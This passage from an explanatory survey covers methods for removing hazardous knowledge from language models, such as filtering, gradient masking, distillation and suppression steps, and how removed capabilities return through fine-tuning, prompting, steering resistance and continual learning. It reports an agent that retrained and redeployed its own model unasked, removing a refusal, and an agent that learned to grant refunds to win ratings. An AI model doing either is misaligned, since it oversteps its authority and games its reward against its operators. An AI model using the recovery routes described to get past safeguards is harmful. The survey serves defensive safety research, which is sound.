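The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to models trained from scratch. An attacker would need less extra compute because they start with a model already trained on English and biology. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after removal.

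Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by making the classifier flag more tokens, but this also removes more harmless text.

A model that knows nothing about a subject can be hard to teach to refuse questions about it, depending on how its training data was filtered. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

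### Confining knowledge to disposable weights

Filters miss some hazardous documents and discard some harmless ones, and reducing either error increases the other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the *Deep Ignorance* filter catches 98% of hazardous documents but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. It therefore discards about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones it removes.

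An alternative is to let the model learn from hazardous text but control which weights store the knowledge, then delete those weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced this approach. The method leaves the forward computation unchanged and blocks parts of the gradient during backpropagation, using different masks for different data.

In one experiment, a gradient mask let the word "California" train only a single coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The mask had never applied to these words, so related knowledge had collected in that coordinate without being labeled.

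To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add spare neurons to the network, route the unwanted knowledge into them during training, and delete them afterwards. They tested this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 words related to virology. Deleting the neurons damaged the model generally, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training. They then tried to recover the capability by retraining the model on two documents about hazardous biology, which is a very weak attack. Afterwards, its loss on other such documents was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation lowered the 0.182 only to 0.171, so the method had removed more than the words themselves.

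Selective Gradient Masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, masks the updates to the weights instead of the error signal passing between layers. It divides the network into a small set of weights $\theta_f$ for the target subject and a large remainder $\theta_r$, and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Forward run | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
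| Labelled as the target subject | Uses all weights | Only $\theta_f$ |
| Labelled as harmless | Sets $\theta_f$ to zero | Only $\theta_r$ |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | Both |

On target text, the training procedure computes the whole gradient and then zeroes the part that belongs to $\theta_r$. For plain gradient descent, the update is

$$\Delta(\theta_f, \theta_r) = -\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_f}\mathcal{L},\; 0).$$

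The labelled harmless text teaches the rest of the network to work without $\theta_f$. After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero for good.

The unlabelled row matters most, because it includes the hazardous documents that a classifier misses. These documents can change any weight, but if $\theta_f$ already helps to predict them, little error remains to change the other weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Preventative steering works on the same principle.

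Shilov and colleagues measured how well absorption works by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted $\theta_f$, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore $0.965/144$, or about 0.7%. With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though this is a narrow range for predicting the behaviour of much larger models.

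In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and targeted biology for removal. In each layer, $\theta_f$ contained one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model performed worse on biology than either filtered model. Its performance on the related subjects was between theirs, so it kept some knowledge of chemistry and medicine that the strictly filtered model lacked.

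They then retrained the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until each matched the biology loss of an untreated model. The RMU model needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and Selective Gradient Masking models 92 million each. Part of the masked model's resistance probably reflects general weakness. It needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, and later in retraining it behaved like a weakly filtered model whose training had stopped early.

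The relearning budgets therefore give little reason to prefer masking to a good filter. Masking's advantages are that it tolerates missing labels and produces two models from one training run, one with the target knowledge and one without. The developer has to keep the model with the knowledge secure, since $\theta_f$ still holds all of it.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this to several subjects. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five combinations they tested would have required five times as much training. In models of up to five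 billion parameters, switching a module off had much the same effect as filtering. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and the researchers expect that more tokens would restore part of the knowledge.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with gradient routing on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Small added modules absorb unwanted behaviour while the pretrained weights stay frozen. The experiments don't test how well the method would confine knowledge during pretraining at that size.

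### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Filtering and masking have to begin before the model exists. A developer who already has a trained model can instead make it unlearn a subject and then distil it into another network.

The case for starting again with fresh weights comes from an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a network with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second network, the oracle, on the English alone, so it behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should.

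They then trained the bilingual network to give the same next-token probabilities as the oracle in both languages, until almost no difference remained. The bilingual network still learned Korean much faster than the oracle at every learning rate they tried, so resistance to relearning does not depend only on behaviour. A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Experiments with arithmetic, using an oracle that had never been trained on multiplication or division, gave the same result.

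The training signal explains the difference. If $p_S$ is the list of probabilities that the student gives to the possible next tokens and $p_T$ the teacher's list, the error that distillation sends back from the student's logits is

$$p_S - p_T.$$

Once the bilingual network's outputs match the oracle's, this error is zero, so training stops changing any circuits for processing Korean that remain in the network. A network with random weights has no such circuits, and it can learn to match the oracle's poor predictions on Korean text without forming them.

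A developer has no oracle, meaning a model trained on filtered data, so Bruce Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They trained students to match the teachers' probabilities on unlabelled pretraining text, including the Korean text. The students relearned the unwanted subject much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as an oracle.

How well the student resists relearning depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher trained to maximise its uncertainty about multiplication and division kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and got only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems right. An RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

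Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Bruce Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages the unlearned network instead of replacing it, then repairs the damage by distillation. If $\theta_u$ are the unlearned weights and $N$ is random noise of the size normally used to start a new network, the student begins at

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

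The student is the unlearned network when $\alpha = 0$ and a newly initialized one when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and receives noise at 6% of the scale normally used to initialize weights.

A larger $\alpha$ made the student harder to retrain, but the repair took more compute. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, whereas the arithmetic model needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Stone and Jupp's result for linear networks with shrunken weights may be relevant, since it suggests that repairing such a network on English need not revive its Korean.

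At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The reduction in labeling could matter more than the reduction in compute if reliable labels need experts.

The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. UNDO made a Gemma model with two billion parameters harder to retrain on the WMDP subjects, but the model's score on general questions fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Bruce Lee and colleagues could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining had used, and they suspect that the student model had not finished recovering. A developer with the original data could test this, but it would take much more compute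 than ordinary unlearning. Companies that distil large models into cheaper ones already do most of that computation.

### Suppression steps during pretraining

Filtering gives a model no signal about how to behave on the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed documents to provide one. They rank web documents by medical content and remove the top ones, amounting to 20% of all tokens. The model pretrains on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which make up 5% of the original corpus. In the simplest form, the two kinds of step are

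$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{kept}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}},$$

where $c$, usually 5, sets the strength of the suppression.

Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive and counted the tokens it needed to reach the loss of an unfiltered model on other PubMed papers. The table gives the results for models with 1,030 million parameters, for which they set $c$ to 3. The first three columns of numbers show how much each model's loss before the attack differed from the unfiltered model's on general text, on the right answers to biology questions, and on the right answers to medical questions.

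| Method | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10M |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23M |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15M |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09M |

RMU produced the worst medical answers before the attack but added only 50,000 tokens to the budget. DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone and did less damage to biology performance than RMU or token filtering. Its advantage over filtering was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size.

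The order of RMU and filtering differs from Rathi and Radford's because the experiments start from different models. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to a model that had learned medicine, so retraining could restore access to that knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model trained without most medical text.

The 20-fold increase in budget cannot come mainly from removing medical knowledge, because the filtered model lacks most of it. Some medical knowledge survives document filtering, but token filtering removes more of it and only doubles the budget. Most of DETER's effect therefore seems to come from making medicine harder to learn, and an attacker might find a way around that. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker choose the best learning rate and schedule, but they tried no other kind of attack on the weights.

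The obstacle also mattered less in a longer attack scored on medical questions instead of PubMed text. By the end, the DETER model still did worse than the filtered model but no worse than the token-filtered one.

Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it works in DETER because ordinary pretraining keeps restoring useful predictions while the suppression steps oppose medical ones. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for the pretraining and suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared one set, suppression looked far stronger before the fine-tuning attack, but nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the attack's first few steps. In a model with 224 million parameters, the loss on biology text also rose by 54.1 with shared averages, compared with 2.0 with separate ones.

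### Why filtering looks weak in one test and strong in another

Glarou and Jaggi found that 100,000 tokens undo document filtering by their measure, whereas filtering withstood 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, but they measure different things.

Part of the gap comes from the different criteria for a successful attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, an attack had to restore the ability to answer questions about hazardous biology, whereas in the DETER experiments it only had to lower the loss on PubMed text to that of an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches the vocabulary and layout of research papers as well as medicine, so a filtered model can probably match that loss while still knowing less medicine than the unfiltered one.

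The subjects also differ. Medicine is a large field that overlaps heavily with the biology the model keeps, and it is common in ordinary web text. Hazardous biology is narrower, and its specialised facts are harder to learn from other text.

Scale also matters, because the smaller model, with 1.03 billion parameters, was trained on about 20 billion tokens and the larger one on 550 billion. As a share of pretraining, the budgets are about 0.0005% for the smaller model and 0.055% for the larger, so the ratio between them falls from 3,000 to about 110.

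The number of training steps needed to restore a capability depends on the attacker's choices as well as the model. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps comes from training on scientific text at one learning rate. Rosati and colleagues trained one of the filtered models on actual test questions at a higher rate, and it passed 60% after only about 126 steps.

A relearning budget is therefore informative only beside another from the same experiment. The table compares the four approaches on that basis.

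| Approach | When it acts | Main cost | What the relearning test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Before pretraining | Under 1% extra compute for the document filter, plus lost harmless text | Hazardous-biology questions at 6.9B parameters: over ten times the budget of later safeguards |
| Selective Gradient Masking | Throughout pretraining | 5–6% more compute for equal general performance | Loss on biology text at 254M: seven times RMU's budget, equal to strict filtering |
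| UNDO | After pretraining and unlearning | 60–80% of the compute of retraining | Korean and arithmetic at about 100M: close to perfect filtering at the strongest setting |
| DETER | Throughout pretraining, on filtered data | Extra suppression steps and some loss of biology | Loss on medical papers at 1,030M: 20 times the budget of filtering alone |

### Rebuilding a capability from what remains

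All four approaches face an objection that Cloud and colleagues raise in arguing for gradient routing. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Removing only weapon-related text may leave a model able to work out the rest, while removing everything that could help would make it useless for biology. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than a filter can, but concede that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

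Researchers can use protein language models to measure how much a network can rebuild. These models learn to predict hidden parts of a protein's amino acid sequence, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect the protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with and without viral proteins, then compared their predictions about viral mutations with laboratory measurements. They scored the models by rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions rank the mutations in the same order as the measurements.

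As models trained on unfiltered data grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained on data with viral proteins filtered out, the score rose by 0.071, about 36% as much (confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally.

Further training on permitted data also restored some of the capability. Maiwald and colleagues took a large model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives and fine-tuned it on measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On viral measurements less closely related to the new training data, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead on the first set.

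Other results count against the objection. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families of virus, the models became worse at predicting those families but hardly changed on the rest. Knowledge of one family evidently did little to replace data about another. An attacker could more easily fine-tune a model on the missing families, since most viral sequences are public. Such fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data.

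So far, larger language models show no sign of recovering more of the knowledge filtered from their training data than smaller ones do. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in Rathi and Radford's experiments, which went up to 1.8 billion parameters, and in Roland and colleagues', which went up to five billion. But those comparisons rest mainly on how well the models predict text, and a model that reasons at length might derive facts it cannot recall. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, giving monitoring software more to detect. This safeguard works only for models that run on their developers' servers.

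## Recovery while the model is in use

A removed capability can return after release even if no outsider retrains the model. As a model generates text, it processes its own earlier words and whatever a user or search tool supplies. Some systems also save notes from past tasks or keep training.

### Restarting an answer under steering

Self-repair happens while the network computes a single token, but a model can also recover over the course of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics. One model sometimes stopped partway through, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. They call this Endogenous Steering Resistance (ESR).

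They used 38 requests for explanations, on topics from mathematics to housekeeping. In each trial they chose a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the request and added its direction to the residual stream at every token. Weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced gibberish, so they chose a strength for each feature at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started again, then scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the steered topic.

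In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It began with an explanation about standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. Then it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a new explanation, which scored 75 despite a stray reference to a law of optics.

A response counts as ESR if the model starts again and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 trials and improved in about half of those, for an ESR rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Size may not explain the difference, because the models also differ in architecture and training. The method misses responses in which the model drifts back to the question without saying so.

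Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials, so steering must have triggered the restarts, either directly through the altered activations or indirectly through the off-topic text. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of a steered answer to an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B and let it continue. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful one less likely.

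Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. For 447 ESR episodes, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, using a simpler relevance score. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it, and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage that was written without steering and was as long as the model's own corrected text. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because an episode counts as ESR only if the restart improved the answer, and the other two conditions had no such requirement.

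To find features involved in the restarts, they paired the model's answers with either the right question or a wrong one and found 26 features that responded differently to the two. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%, and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity produced no such fall. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happened without them. About half of the features were more active on mismatched answers and the rest on matched ones, so they don't form a simple off-topic detector.

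These results don't show that the model intends to resist steering, or even detects that someone is steering it. A fixed controller can correct a machine's course by measuring its position, and a language model can similarly use the text written so far to track its own output. A model trained to follow instructions would also be expected to return to the question.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that ESR could block both harmful and helpful steering, because the model has no way to tell them apart. They did not test steering towards honesty, refusal or harmful content, where the steered text might not look like a mistake. Users may be able to strengthen ESR through the prompt. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to return to the topic if it strayed raised the ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. If a safety measure failed 14.8% of the time, and each attempt were independent, a user would have a 55% chance of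 getting past it at least once in five tries.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A user can also give a model the information that its developer removed. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning" and argue that it limits even perfect unlearning. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the forbidden material, they expect that a suitable prompt can achieve

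$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X).$$

They illustrate this with a model that knows a few basic concepts and builds others from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. Suppose the developer removes "tiger" completely. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but the model would then lose the concept of a zebra too.

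Retraining from scratch without any text about tigers would not help, because the user's definition replaces that text. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent harmful use also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They accept that filters have limits too, because a user can split a forbidden task into questions that look harmless on their own, and a refusal can reveal which recipe is dangerous. Their argument doesn't apply to unlearning for privacy, which aims to remove the influence of someone's data, whatever users later type.

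*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* tested the idea on models trained without hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, then asked the models the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Models treated with Circuit Breaking, which disrupts the activations on hazardous text, did not, even though the abstract contained the answer. Combining the two methods therefore protected against more kinds of attack than filtering alone, but no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

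Shumailov and colleagues reason that if ununlearning works on a model that never saw the material, imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. The Circuit Breaking result is evidence against this, because a model with an inhibitor may be unable to use new information that a model with no knowledge of the subject could use. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports a similar effect. After Gemma-2B-IT unlearned a set of facts through existing methods, its performance on questions whose prompts included those facts fell by 15.5% to 100%. The paper treats this as a flaw because people may have good reasons to supply the information. A developer might welcome the effect for hazardous biology, although the protection lasts only until someone retrains the model.

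### Missing facts and missing skill

O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert given the facts in the abstract. The filtered models' success shows that they can still read technical prose and find an answer in it, but not that they could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed.

A skill such as speaking Korean is harder to put in a prompt than a fact such as the year an organisation was founded, which takes only one sentence. Instructions and worked examples can convey some skills, although Shumailov and colleagues note that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description. Their tiger example assumes that the model can already combine the concepts it has, since otherwise the definition would be of little use.

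Researchers could distinguish missing facts from missing skill by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model all the relevant facts, then setting problems that require combining those facts. If the filtered model still did worse, it would be missing skill as well as facts.

The distinction also affects how dangerous the supplied text is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when the task is to look something up, but less so if the model searches better than its user or can combine sources the user doesn't understand.

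Supplying knowledge through the prompt can be useful too. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of hazardous biology only when trusted researchers are using it.

### The last-mover argument

Text in a prompt disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it. Continual learning means that a model keeps updating its behaviour from new experience, by changing its weights or, in a looser sense, by adding to a memory. Some researchers worry that this will deprive safety interventions of an advantage they now have, which is that developers can apply them last. The argument has four premises:

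1. Developers can apply and test an intervention after all other training, then freeze the weights.
2. Future models will go on learning after release.
3. That learning will weaken the intervention or restore what it removed.
4. Developers will not be able to prevent or reverse the damage as fast as it builds up.

If all four hold, a safety test before release says little about the model that people are using months later.

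**Developers are the last to change a model's weights.** This assumption is broadly true of models that run on a company's servers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluation and deployment, so evaluators test the same weights that users get. Developers do release updates, but they can test each version first. The assumption is already false for open-weight models, which others can retrain.

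**Models will keep learning while in use.** Developers have a strong commercial incentive to let them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that cannot learn a team's conventions and repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that developers give up performance indefinitely if they largely ignore the feedback a deployed system receives. But in January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual weight updates had not reached frontier models at scale and might be a long way off.

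A model's weights can also change without a deliberate continual-learning programme. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a September 2026 experiment in which a coding agent had to fix an application that was giving wrong answers. The agent and the application ran on the same open-weight model. Without being told to train a model, the agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version. Irregular also showed that such retraining could remove a learned refusal.

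**Later learning weakens the intervention.** Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals and restore unlearned knowledge, and letting an agent learn from its own activity seems to carry the same risk. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, such as coding problems, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Safety scores fell in every model, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Several models started from versions that had little safety training to lose, but scores also fell for an instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters.

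Memory can have this effect without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With the summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Its success rate at producing such code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same tendency in seven models. The agents stored lessons from harmless web and household tasks and retrieved three for each new task. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks on which the agents behaved unsafely.

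| Model | No memory | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons therefore made the agents less safe, and retrieving more lessons made the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that the lessons describe how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. On household tasks, however, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses arose because a lesson had corrected the format of the agent's output, which made the agent better at carrying out tasks in general, including harmful ones.

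A single experience can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The rating acted as an error signal, but it measured the customer's satisfaction rather than the company's interests.

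These studies mainly concern refusals and judgement. They don't show that a model would relearn hazardous biology in ordinary use, and relearning it would presumably require relevant text. A model that updates its weights from documents it reads could acquire knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, and a malicious user could supply documents containing it a few at a time.

A developer who controls the updates can screen them, undo them or repeat the intervention, so the premise that developers can't keep up with recovery is the most doubtful one.

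### Screening updates and repeating the intervention

A developer can screen the samples that a model learns from, for example with the gradient-based selection that Bach and colleagues proposed. But they also cite work in which only ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety, so a filter for a continually learning model would have to miss very few harmful samples.

Developers who check each update separately can also miss slow changes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any one step. If each update raised the rate of unsafe answers by 0.05 percentage points, 1,000 updates would raise it by 50 points. But a test of 500 requests has a sampling error of about one point when the true rate is 5%, so it would almost certainly miss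 the effect of a single update. Developers can catch such drift by comparing the current model with the one they released, as well as with the previous version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model differs too much from the version that evaluators tested, but choosing what to measure is difficult. Distance between weights is as poor a guide here as it was for unlearning. Behavioural tests are more direct, but a model that learns from all its conversations may also learn from the tests. A developer could prevent this by switching off learning during evaluations.

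Another proposal is to freeze the parts of a model responsible for safety and let the other parts learn. This may not work, because in experiments on edited facts, Llama 2 lost many edits even when fine-tuning left the edited layers unchanged.

Developers can also repeat the intervention. DETER, which repeated a suppression step throughout pretraining, is some evidence that doing this regularly can work while a model learns, although its developers controlled all the training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting, which continual-learning researchers have long studied. Standard remedies include mixing old examples into new training and penalising changes to important weights.

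How well repeated repairs work depends on how much each one restores. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models additional safety training, its rate of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. They also instructed the coding agent with a memory to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss.

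A simple model shows why the size of the repair matters. Suppose each period of learning raises the rate of unsafe answers by $d$ points, and each repair leaves a fraction $q$ of the accumulated rise. If $s_n$ is the rise that remains after repair $n$, then

$$s_{n+1} = q\,(s_n + d), \qquad s_n \to \frac{qd}{1-q}.$$

With $d = 4$ and a repair that removes half of the rise, the rate settles at 4 points above its original level after each repair and 8 points above it just before the next. If the repair removes only a tenth, these figures become 36 and 40. Repeated repairs can therefore keep drift within limits, but those limits may be too high to be safe. Real drift may speed up or level off.

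Undoing an update avoids this accumulation. A developer can restore saved weights, but the model then loses anything useful it has learned since. Memories in plain text are easier to manage because people and monitoring software can read them and delete a harmful entry without changing the rest. Deciding which entries are harmful is still hard, since each lesson in Zhao and colleagues' experiments looked innocent. Storing examples of refusals made their agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

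All these remedies require access to the running system. If a continually learning model has open weights, its users decide which updates to keep and whether to repeat any safety training.
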